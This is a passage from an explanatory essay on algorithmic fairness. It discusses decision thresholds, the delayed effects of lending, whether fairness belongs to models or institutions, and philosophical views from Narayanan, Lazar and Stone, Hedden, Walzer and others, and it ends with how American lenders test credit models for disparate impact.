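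The objective can include later effects too. In an early example, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled how lending changes borrowers' credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. By the same threshold rule, a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 150/(75 + 150), or about 67%. The hypothetical lender in Hardt and colleagues' study broke even at 82%. Extra loans to people whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 82% would lose that lender money but raise the borrowers' scores on average, while loans to people below 67% would lower their scores on average. Liu and colleagues proved that selection-rate parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how far the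 criterion makes the bank lower its threshold.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a decision. In the model of Penn and Patty, someone complies with a rule if their personal cost of complying is at most:

r × (TPR − FPR)

Here r is what a favourable decision is worth, TPR is the chance of getting one after complying, and FPR is the chance of getting one without complying. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Suppose TPR is 80%, FPR is 20% and r is 1. People with costs up to 0.6 then comply, which is about 73% of the first group and 34% of the second. To raise the second group to 73%, the institution must make a favourable decision worth about 2.7 to its members while keeping it worth 1 to the first group.

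Penn and Patty show that equal consequences can sometimes equalise the base rates too, if the share of people with costs below some positive level is the same in both groups. None of this helps with facts people can no longer change, such as a past conviction or a medical diagnosis.

### Need, benefit and the number of places

A risk score predicts what will happen to a person, but an institution that offers help also needs to know what the help will change. A pupil with an 80% chance of failing may fail with or without a tutor, while one with a 40% chance may need only a few lessons to pass. In the tutoring example, b was the same for everyone who would otherwise fail, which hides this difference. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a workshop paper, argues that many automated systems built to solve prediction problems are policy interventions once an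 institution uses them, and that designers should treat them as such.

Giving places in the care programme to the sickest patients may be quite different from giving them to the patients it would help most. Using the hospital data, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated how much each patient's health would improve from joining the programme. This estimated benefit had a correlation of only 0.05 with the patient's number of chronic conditions. The estimate comes from a simple regression, so it is far from conclusive. A randomised trial would give better evidence, but it would also mean withholding help from some people by chance.

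Money spent on better predictions is also unavailable for other improvements. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives conditions, within several common statistical models, under which better prediction increases welfare more than wider access does. In the tutoring example, suppose the school has only 700 places and gives them to everyone who scores 80%. Of those pupils, 560 would otherwise fail and 140 would pass anyway. Adding 350 places for the pupils who score 40% is worth 350 units. Replacing 70 of the 140 unnecessary offers with offers to pupils who would otherwise fail is also worth 350 units, since each replacement gains 4 and avoids a loss of 1. The school should therefore compare the price of 350 more places with the price of a model that makes half as many wrong offers, which a developer asked only for the most accurate model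 will never do.

### Who supplies the costs?

All of these methods need someone to decide how good or bad each outcome is, and that judgement can determine the whole policy. If wrongly detaining someone is nine times as bad as rightly detaining someone is good, the court in the first example detains nobody. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 75% and the court detains all 700 people who score 80%. The court could not find the right ratio by collecting more data on re-arrests.

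Instead of choosing a value for c, the Broward County study fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, the share COMPAS had labelled medium or high risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing some value of c, so the COMPAS labels in effect determined how much value was placed on a defendant's liberty. The study also gave every defendant the same c, although detention can do more harm to a single parent than to someone without children. If the costs differed between people, a single threshold would no longer be the best rule.

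In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure how much people value liberty by asking them to choose between spending a given time in jail and being the victim of a given crime. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. For example, if a month in jail is as bad as being robbed, then detaining someone for a month to prevent one robbery is worthwhile only if the robbery would otherwise be certain. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain by this standard.

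This is good evidence that the harms can be studied, and that making them explicit can lead to a much more radical conclusion than a parity condition would. But the answers concern imagined events, and people who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like. The comparison also leaves out harm to the detainee's family and the fear of crime among people who never become victims.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, name uncertainty, subjectivity and aggregation as general problems for judging actions by their outcomes. An institution rarely knows all the effects of a policy in advance, people value the same effects differently, and there is no agreed way to combine their values. Card and Smith think that consequences are a strong basis for criticising fairness definitions but may not give a practical way to choose an action. The political scientist Charles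 Lindblom doubted that officials could state their values before facing a particular choice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who assume that the policymaker's preferences are known, suggest inferring them from choices between pairs of realistic scenarios. They acknowledge that some policymakers may not want to say openly how much they value racial equality.

Some parts of the context are hard to include in an objective that trades benefits against harms. A defendant's right to challenge the evidence doesn't normally depend on whether the benefits of the hearing justify its expense. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues accept that someone might favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust and so leads to better outcomes later. An objective could include trust, but someone who values a fair process for its own sake would not give it up for a benefit elsewhere, however large.

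The optimisation also compares only the actions it is given. The ride programme leaves in place the possibility of jail for missing court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from issuing arrest warrants for missed court dates might be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail.

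## Is fairness a property of the model or of the institution?

No measurement of the algorithm that allocates free rides to court would reveal that judges could keep people out of jail by issuing fewer warrants. Researchers who think fairness belongs to institutions start from cases like this, and their writings combine three claims:

- The right fairness criterion depends on the context.
- Measurements of a model are poor evidence of what happens to people.
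- A model considered apart from its use cannot be fair or unfair at all.

These claims need different kinds of support. Nearly everyone accepts that the right criterion depends on the context, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who set thresholds by weighing the good and bad effects of each decision. Whether a model's measurements are good evidence is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bank that approves loans automatically and a court where judges read the scores. The claim that a model cannot be fair or unfair is philosophical, so studies of outcomes can't settle it.

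### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make all three claims in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They criticize abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Software engineers depend on abstraction, but it removes the social setting, which Selbst and colleagues think people need even to understand what fairness means. They describe five mistakes that result, which they call traps.

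The framing trap is to assess fairness while leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A risk tool may come with a guarantee that, at given thresholds, the treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a stated amount. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the tool. Suppose the tool labels 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants high-risk, and a judge detains all the Black defendants with that label, half the white ones, and no one else. The detention rates are then 30% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants, even though the tool satisfies selection-rate parity.

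In the portability trap, a developer moves a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers value reusable code, and Selbst and colleagues cite the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues, which works with any type of model, as a clear example of portable design. They compare such tools to light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed there because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. A fairness method built for hiring may fail in a court for similar reasons, and even two courts may differ too much to use the same method.

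The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An American employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A criterion computed from outcomes gives the same result for both. The four-fifths guideline for selection rates is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The employer can argue that its test is job-related, and the worker can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. People also disagree about what counts as discrimination and change their minds over time, but a criterion written into code fixes one definition.

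Developers fall into the ripple effect trap when they ignore how a tool changes the organisation that adopts it. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and preventing further crimes by the same person. A risk score addresses only the last of these aims, and judges who see it may start to give that aim more weight. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, point out that this would significantly change sentencing policy without public discussion.

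Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A state that wants to detain fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, and would then need no risk score for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* suggests lotteries as another alternative, since they can distribute scarce resources such as housing or research funding more fairly and transparently.

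Selbst and colleagues also say that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. In their view, calling a tool fair apart from its social context is a category error because it ascribes to the tool a property that it can't have.

The traps don't prove that fairness is a property of the institution rather than the model. If a judge ignores a score or gives it too much weight, that is a reason to distrust measurements of the model. The generators and the dismissal show that a criterion may be unsuitable or incomplete. All of this could be true even if some models were unfair in themselves.

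Selbst and colleagues' remedy is also fairly moderate. They advise developers to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a legal requirement, in the system whose fairness they assess. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) likewise treats fairness as a property of the whole decision system. It still calls for designers to choose a fairness definition, but argues that the definition should reflect a theory of distributive justice and concern how decisions affect people's lives. Someone who denies that fairness is a property of models can therefore still use much of the mathematics of fairness.

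### Narayanan's case against the discrimination frame

In his essay, Narayanan concludes that the movement for algorithmic fairness, which he dates to a little over a decade ago, has prevented very little harm. He finds only a few successes. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, for example, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. His conclusion is a former insider's reading of well-known examples, and nobody has counted the harms that the movement prevented.

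Narayanan's explanation is that the movement looks at nearly everything in terms of discrimination, comparing how a system treats different groups. A risk tool can also wrong defendants by being too hard to understand or challenge, even if it treats them equally. He thinks comparing groups became dominant because it suited so many people. It gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and lawyers new questions under established law. Journalists could rely on readers to react more strongly to discrimination than to a missing right of appeal. Advocates could present redistribution as enforcing existing law and so seem to avoid a political fight, while companies found bias audits less threatening than deeper reform.

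Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, found that the same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A tool this arbitrary could still pass a bias audit, just as a lottery satisfies both selection-rate parity and error-rate parity. Narayanan thinks such a tool would demean candidates even if it passed, because it makes them perform for a machine. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs in places such as shops and call centres, so the harm falls mainly on poorer people, a pattern that an audit of a single system can't detect.

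One of Narayanan's three reasons why algorithms continue to cause harm is that a disparity is sometimes a symptom of a broken institution. A company that doesn't know how to recognise good employees will not learn how by removing bias from its software. The institution itself must be reformed, though Narayanan concedes that existing reform movements have a mixed record.

In other cases, people lack procedural protections such as explanations and appeals. These protections require staff, and institutions often automate to save on staff. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

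The remaining cases involve political disagreements that scholars can't resolve. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. Amazon said it had considered only efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but he doesn't think a fairness criterion can determine how much past injustice a retailer must correct. One can devise a criterion to fit almost any answer, and he would leave the choice to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. This is a good argument against letting researchers choose the criterion, but a weaker one against having a criterion at all, because a public that had settled the question might well want its answer written down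 and checked.

Narayanan proposes instead to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", public or private organisations in which officials and algorithms together make policies and apply them to individuals. He thinks many technologists wrongly assume that in such organisations leaders state their goals, experts find the policy that best achieves them, and front-line staff apply it as written. If organisations did work this way, machine learning would seem able to replace both the experts and the staff.

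Front-line staff, however, use judgment as well as rules. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, came across a photograph of a Black child among white relatives, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". Facebook banned dehumanising speech, but its rules did not cover an effect created by the image and caption together, and she could not persuade her manager to remove the post. Most organisations give staff discretion because no policy can anticipate every case. To judge whether such an organisation is fair, a researcher has to study how its staff use that discretion.

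Narayanan still wants researchers to measure the costs and benefits of human review, or of outreach to under-represented job applicants, as closely as they have studied the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### Can officials state their values first?

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) cast doubt on the idea that leaders begin by stating their goals. Lindblom argued that officials discover what they value by choosing between policies. How much they want one thing depends on how much of another they must give up, so a general ranking of values is of little use to them. A benefits official may be unable to say whether speed matters more than accuracy, but can probably say whether cutting the wait from six weeks to four would be worth 50 more wrong refusals a year. An official who accepted that trade might still reject a further cut to two weeks if it meant another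 50 wrong refusals a year. Lindblom thought that, in practice, officials judge a policy to be good when they can agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for.

Machine learning reverses this order, because the developer needs an objective before training starts. Narayanan expects that either the most persistent party will get its goals adopted, or officials will leave the decision to technologists, who have no authority to make it and may choose whatever is easiest to program. His example is organ transplants, where allocation algorithms have favoured measurable benefits, such as the number of lives saved, over considerations such as whether avoidable choices led to a patient's illness. He says this major change in medical ethics happened with little public debate.

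An economist could reply that an objective doesn't need a fixed exchange rate between speed and accuracy, because it can make each further week saved worth less than the one before. Such an objective describes the benefits official's choices well enough, but only after the official has made them. A better reply is that a developer can train several models with different objectives, show officials the policy each would produce, and revise the objective after they choose. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' idea of inferring preferences from choices between realistic scenarios goes some way towards this, and Narayanan also suggests discussing goals while building and testing models. Lindblom's argument is therefore strong against an objective that someone fixes at the start and never reconsiders, but much weaker against optimisation in general.

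### Can a prediction be unjust in itself?

Narayanan's essay appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. The book pairs chapters on disputed questions, and his is paired with *Can We Make Algorithms Fair?* by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Mitchell considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues that no AI system can be completely fair, so she does little to oppose Narayanan directly.

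In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone oppose his view more directly, arguing that predictions can be unjust in themselves, whatever anyone does with them. They hold that a model is just only if nobody can improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 70% of a disadvantaged group and 90% of an advantaged group, and another available model would do so for 80% and 88%. The first model is unjust if the advantaged group's loss of two percentage points is not disproportionate to the disadvantaged group's gain of ten. The principle doesn't specify how large a loss has to be to count as disproportionate.

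Unlike error-rate parity, this principle gives no reason to make a model worse for one group just to match another. The test is whether the disadvantaged group could be better served. The seriousness of the injustice depends on how avoidable the poor performance is, what causes it, and how powerful the organisation using the model is. Lazar and Stone's example is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers have treated lighter skin as the norm. They argue that many kinds of models and measurements work better for people who are already better off, which helps preserve their advantages.

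Lazar and Stone agree that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions. They still assess predictions separately, partly because institutions often use a prediction to justify a decision. That justification becomes circular if the prediction can be assessed only through the decisions it leads to. They also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass democracy. They recommend that engineers test a model across the range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it.

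This is the most direct challenge to the claim that models cannot be fair or unfair. However, Lazar and Stone can't judge a model from its code and data alone either, since they need to know which groups are disadvantaged and why. The two sides still disagree about whether a bad prediction wrongs someone if nobody acts on it. Narayanan could say that the exam software is objectionable only because colleges will use it to accuse students of cheating. The disagreement matters little in practice to a college deciding whether to buy the software, since it has a reason to refuse on either view.

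In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two hypothetical police systems in the same city to argue that Lazar and Stone's principle is incomplete. One system predicts crime from past records, while the other uses evenly spaced cameras to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, so innocent residents there face more stops and searches, but many people find the predictive system less fair. Loi and colleagues say that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain this difference, because both systems operate in the same unjust society. Error rates can't fully explain it either, because the predictive system would still seem less fair if the police demanded stronger evidence from it until its false positive rate matched that of the cameras.

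Loi and colleagues therefore ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who was at the scene. Police would often learn much less from past crime locations, because without segregated housing and disinvestment, crime would probably be spread more evenly. Some location records, such as those of pickpocketing at a busy station, would still be useful. When evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues want institutions to be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people. The test gives a plausible account of the two police systems, but it's hard to apply because nobody can observe the just society. It also requires knowledge of the city's history, which isn't in the model.

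### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) also thinks that predictions can be fair or unfair, but he rejects most of the statistical tests for fairness. In his thought experiment, each person has a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each coin as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

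Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as expected, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Heads predictions (selection rate) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
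| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm fails selection-rate parity, error-rate parity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it uses all the relevant evidence, does not use which room people are in, and predicts as well as any algorithm could. Hedden concludes that it is fair to everyone, so an algorithm can be fair without satisfying any of those criteria. But the algorithm is calibrated, so calibration may still be necessary for fairness.

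The gaps arise because risk is spread differently within the two groups, as in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' diabetes example. Lazar and Stone accept that nothing unjust happens in the two rooms, because the gaps have an innocent cause, neither room is disadvantaged, and nothing depends on the predictions. But if the game were repeated many times and everyone whose coin the algorithm expected to land heads paid a fine, people in room B whose coins landed tails would be fined more often than their counterparts in room A, which would start to look unfair. It would look worse if the people in room B were already poor because of past injustice. Lazar and Stone object that Hedden's example leaves out the features that make real predictions unjust.

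Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It gives much less reason to ignore them in practice, because nobody knows a defendant's true probability of re-arrest. A gap in real error rates may come from an innocent difference in how risk is distributed within the groups, or from poor data about one group, and someone has to find out which.

Other philosophers doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and that there is no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. On this view, adjusting a finished model to reduce a gap in false positive rates could be acceptable in principle.

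### Criteria as diagnostics

A middle position is to use a criterion to look for problems without requiring a model to satisfy it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan took this view in their textbook. They considered error-rate parity meaningful but, as Narayanan recalls, thought that fairness measures were at best diagnostics, not constraints. On this view, an unequal error rate is a reason to investigate the whole decision system. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* says that many fairness interventions are possible and necessary, but that only a small fraction of them are technical fixes.

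A diagnostic can also miss a problem. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), which discusses models of health outcomes, warns that biased records can hide errors about particular groups. For example, if a clinic often fails to diagnose a disease in one group, a model may predict the recorded diagnoses equally well for everyone while underestimating how many people in that group have it. Testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the error.

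Ben Green and Lily Hu argued that the impossibility theorems prove only that certain statistics conflict, not that fairness itself is impossible. The focus on gaps between groups also drew attention away from how often COMPAS was wrong about both Black and white defendants. Green later contrasted "formal" fairness, which examines one decision procedure in isolation, with "substantive" fairness, which begins with the inequalities behind a difference between groups and what the decision does to the people it disadvantages. Under the substantive approach, an institution can try to reduce those inequalities or make the decision less harmful. For example, if a high risk score leads to a text-message reminder instead of jail, the false positive rates remain unequal but matter much less. The theorems still hold, but the institution's choice of which fairness criterion to give up has smaller consequences.

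### Ideals in an unjust society

Some of this disagreement repeats an older one in political philosophy. John Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which works out what a just society would look like if everyone complied with its principles, from non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and with people who don't comply. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that research on fair machine learning is a small-scale form of ideal theory, because researchers pick a condition that would hold in a fair world, such as equal error rates across groups, and treat the size of any gap as the distance from that world. They object that a developer may be unable to close one gap without widening another, and that nobody can tell from the size of a gap what caused it or who ought to correct it.

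Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, describes three forms a non-ideal approach could take. Some researchers would look for particular injustices and reduce them, without first defining a fair model. Others would rank the available options, following Amartya Sen's argument that people can compare two societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like. An agency could then ask whether a model is better than its current caseworkers on several measures, even if the model fails every parity criterion. A third group would keep the ideal as a long-term target and ask which steps towards it are feasible and acceptable now.

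The other approaches that Sahlgren describes try to replace convenient assumptions with facts about the past, such as the discrimination that shaped the records, or about what happens after the prediction, such as how staff read the score. Researchers can also study the effects of a fairness rule when only some institutions follow it.

Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness as the aim with repair and redress for past wrongs. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that under structural injustice, relying on algorithms is itself procedurally unjust, because an algorithm used on its own has too crude a model of which cases are relevantly alike. For example, two applicants with the same income and debts may look identical in a bank's records even if one has faced discrimination all their working life.

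Sahlgren thinks ideal and non-ideal approaches answer different questions and can complement each other. An agency that compares its model with its caseworkers needs some standard for deciding whether a drop in wrongful refusals matters more than a longer wait for an appeal, but it doesn't need to know what a perfectly fair agency would be like.

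## Do different institutions need different criteria?

An agency's standard for judging its model may depend on what the agency hands out. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution, which comes from what the good means to the people who share it. He thought Americans expect medical care to go to people who need it, punishment to people who deserve it, places in higher education to the talented, and wealth to those with skill or luck in the market. He called these areas spheres and accepted inequality within each. In his view, injustice begins when success in one sphere gives someone control over another, as when a rich person buys votes.

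A system can meet parity criteria and still be unjust under Walzer's theory. The health-care model that used medical costs to measure need let past spending influence who got care. Even if it had predicted costs equally well for every group, it would have distributed care by the wrong principle. Walzer also wrote that preventive detention violates the rights of innocent people, even after a fair weighing of its harms and benefits. If he was right, no fairness criterion can make it just to detain people for predicted crimes.

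In *Local Justice* (1992), the social theorist Jon Elster describes how institutions distribute scarce goods, such as donor kidneys and college places, and necessary burdens, such as military service and layoffs. Institutions use lotteries, queues, seniority, need, merit and many other principles, and often combine several for a single good. The American points system for kidneys, for example, gave points for a close tissue match, which makes a transplant more likely to succeed, but also for time on the waiting list and for antibodies that rule out most donors. These principles can conflict, so someone has to decide how many points each is worth.

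Elster also pointed out that these institutions decide separately. A person who falls just below each institution's cut-off could miss out on every good, even if each institution applied its own rule correctly.

Local rules may also preserve injustice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that justice is "our critic not our mirror". Before 1974, for example, American lenders often refused credit to women because of their sex or marital status. Someone who takes the principles of justice from existing practice seems to have no grounds for objecting to those refusals.

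Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that critics don't need new principles, because they can usually show that a good is not being distributed by the principle people already accept for it. The history of lending supports him. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Senate argued in 1976 that nobody should lose credit over characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness. A banker who believed in lending to people who would repay already had a reason to agree.

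Dworkin's answer is harder to rebut. The United States pays for medical care for some poor people and lets the rich buy better care. This could be a market with a few exceptions, a commitment to provide care according to need that the country has failed to honour, or a deliberate compromise. Dworkin argued that choosing between these readings requires a view about what justice demands, which the practice can't supply. So Walzer's reply works when people share a principle and break it, but not when they disagree about the principle. Few people think a lender should refuse someone who would certainly repay, but the two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about which rates a court should equalise.

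### Priority lists before algorithms

Institutions had written rules for choosing between people long before they had predictive models. In *What Is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) point out that researchers usually compare algorithms with human judgement, although American social agencies mostly choose whom to help by sorting people into priority categories. They study waiting lists for housing vouchers and the formulas that divide money between schools. In such systems, officials decide which facts about people count, turn continuous measures such as income into categories, and choose by hand how much priority each category gets.

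Categories can be crude. If a housing agency gives priority to households with incomes below $20,000, a family with $19,900 and a secure home goes ahead of a family with $20,100 that faces eviction next week. A model could combine exact income with other signs of risk. Johnson and Zhang think researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of categories and to the possibility that predictive algorithms could reduce inequality.

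Organised groups can use their power to press officials for a priority category of their own, which may be unfair to people who have no one to represent them. But a category at least shows which principle the agency has chosen. If veterans come first on a housing list, anyone can see that the agency rewards military service. If the agency instead uses a model that predicts homelessness, priority goes to people at high risk, and military service counts only if it improves the prediction. The agency has then changed its principle for distributing housing as well as its method, perhaps without discussing the change.

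### Five institutions compared

What an institution hands out also affects who suffers from its mistakes. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, compare three settings. In cancer screening, missing a case of cancer is much worse than sending a healthy person for another test. With credit cards, they think refusing people who deserve credit does more social harm than lending to people who can't repay. They find the balance much less clear in criminal justice, where failing to prosecute can endanger the public and prosecuting too readily can stigmatise a community.

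Their judgement about credit is debatable, because a default can hurt the borrower too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

| Institution | What it allocates | Who bears its mistakes | What is scarce | Criteria with a good case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court, before trial | Detention | Defendants wrongly detained; victims of people wrongly released | Jail places | Equal false positive rates, or one risk threshold for all |
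| Lender | Loans | Applicants wrongly refused; lenders and borrowers when loans go bad | Money the lender will risk | Similar approval rates, unless a business need justifies the gap |
| Hospital | Tests and extra care | Patients it misses; people who have needless tests | Staff and programme places | One risk threshold for tests; need or expected benefit for places |
| School | Tutoring and admission | Pupils it overlooks | Places | Expected benefit for tutoring; talent, perhaps with diversity, for admission |
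| Welfare office | Investigations | Honest claimants it investigates; taxpayers when it misses fraud | Investigators' time | Equal false positive rates, or equal false positive share |

For welfare checks, the choice between equalising the false positive rate and equalising the false positive share depends on whether the concern is for individuals or for communities. Suppose an office has two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 900 honest people in the first and 500 in the second, and wrongly investigates 10% of the honest people in each. The false positive rates are equal, so every honest claimant runs the same risk. But the false positive shares differ, because the office has wrongly investigated 9% of the first group and 5% of the second. An official who worries about how much suspicion a whole community bears would want to equalise the shares instead.

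A parity condition affects other applicants differently when places are limited. A school with 100 places can admit one more pupil from a disadvantaged group only by turning somebody else away, but a lender can often approve an extra applicant without refusing another if it accepts the added risk.

People also disagree about which criteria suit a single kind of institution. Walzer opposed racial quotas in university admissions because he thought Americans expect careers to be open to talent. Dworkin argued that no fixed set of qualities entitles people to a place at medical school, because the relevant qualities depend on what kinds of doctors society needs. Walzer's view favours ranking applicants by ability, while Dworkin's allows a criterion that gives weight to diversity.

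A designer could derive much of the table from the costs and benefits of each decision, without a theory of spheres, so the table's differences support Walzer only modestly. His theory adds most where people claim a right, such as the right not to be jailed for a crime they haven't committed.

### How American lenders test their models

Lending provides the longest record of an institution applying its own fairness criteria to models, because American law has banned discrimination in credit for about 50 years. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors to find out how lenders comply. The two most important laws are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all credit. At the time of the interviews, lenders expected regulators to enforce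 both laws against disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The laws apply to lenders but not to companies that only sell credit scores.

Everyone who worked for a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually starts by rating a new model's risk, and it tests the model more thoroughly if its output directly affects customers.

To prevent disparate treatment, reviewers exclude legally protected characteristics, such as race, from the input variables. They then ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and whether it correlates so strongly with a protected characteristic that it acts as a proxy. A former regulator described colour-coded lists in which red variables are prohibited, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection with credit.

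Models that approve or price loans also go through a disparate impact review. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.75, which would fall short of the four-fifths guideline used in hiring. This ratio measures selection-rate parity using only approval rates, so a lender can calculate it without knowing who would have repaid.

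One lender in the study instead compared the default rate a model predicted for each group with that group's past rate, and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the differences between groups worse. This is closer to calibration than to selection-rate parity. If past default rates differ widely, a model could pass this test with an adverse impact ratio well below 0.75. So two lenders under the same law may judge the same model by conflicting criteria. An engineer told Black and colleagues that no two institutions seemed to run their tests exactly the same way.

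Lenders also have to infer most applicants' race from surnames and addresses, because they generally don't record it outside mortgages. They use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination and supervises many lenders, indicated in a white paper that it accepted the method. This made testing possible, but Black and colleagues think it also gave lenders a reason not to ask applicants directly. Most testing covers only race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics, including age and religion.

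### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

If a test reveals a large disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, which performs about as well with smaller gaps between groups. The search turns the usual constrained optimisation round, because the lender minimises the gap subject to a limit on lost performance:

minimise gap(m)

subject to performance(m) ≥ (1 − t) × performance of the original model

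Here m is a candidate model and t is the tolerance, the share of performance the lender is willing to give up. If t is 0, the lender will reduce a disparity only when doing so doesn't lower performance.

Most of the people who described a search said their lender removed one input at a time, retrained the model and measured the gap again. This "drop-one" analysis can work for a simple model with few variables. In a complex model, the remaining variables can often supply the same information, so removing one may make little difference. One engineer called the method old-fashioned and said it no longer works. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They then choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

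Tolerances vary widely, and nobody has set an official one. Suppose the lender with the ratio of 0.75 finds another model that approves 50% of Black applicants and 59% of white ones, which raises the ratio to about 0.85. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the true and false positive rates at any threshold, falls by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.49. The lender could adopt the new model if it tolerates a 2% loss, but would keep the old one if it tolerates none.

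Some modellers do insist on no loss at all. A vendor told Black and colleagues about some who called a change of 0.000001 in a similar measure meaningful. Another interviewee found this unfair, because lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. It's hard to see why lenders should accept a loss of that size from data drift but reject a smaller one that would reduce discrimination.

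The fair lending team can only advise business executives, who decide whether to adopt an alternative model or keep the original and accept the legal risk. Disparate impact law never required lenders to eliminate every disparity, since they could defend one by showing a legitimate business need. Some lenders cite projected losses or a real difference in default risk. One lawyer's bank often did not test ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

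Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build their models, because they fear that using race at any stage of development could count as disparate treatment. A separate team tests the finished model, and the modellers may not even see the results. One engineer said that modellers get frustrated when they learn that they must change a model but not what was wrong with it. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic information. A few lenders have begun to let a designated part of the modelling team test the best-performing model once it is complete.

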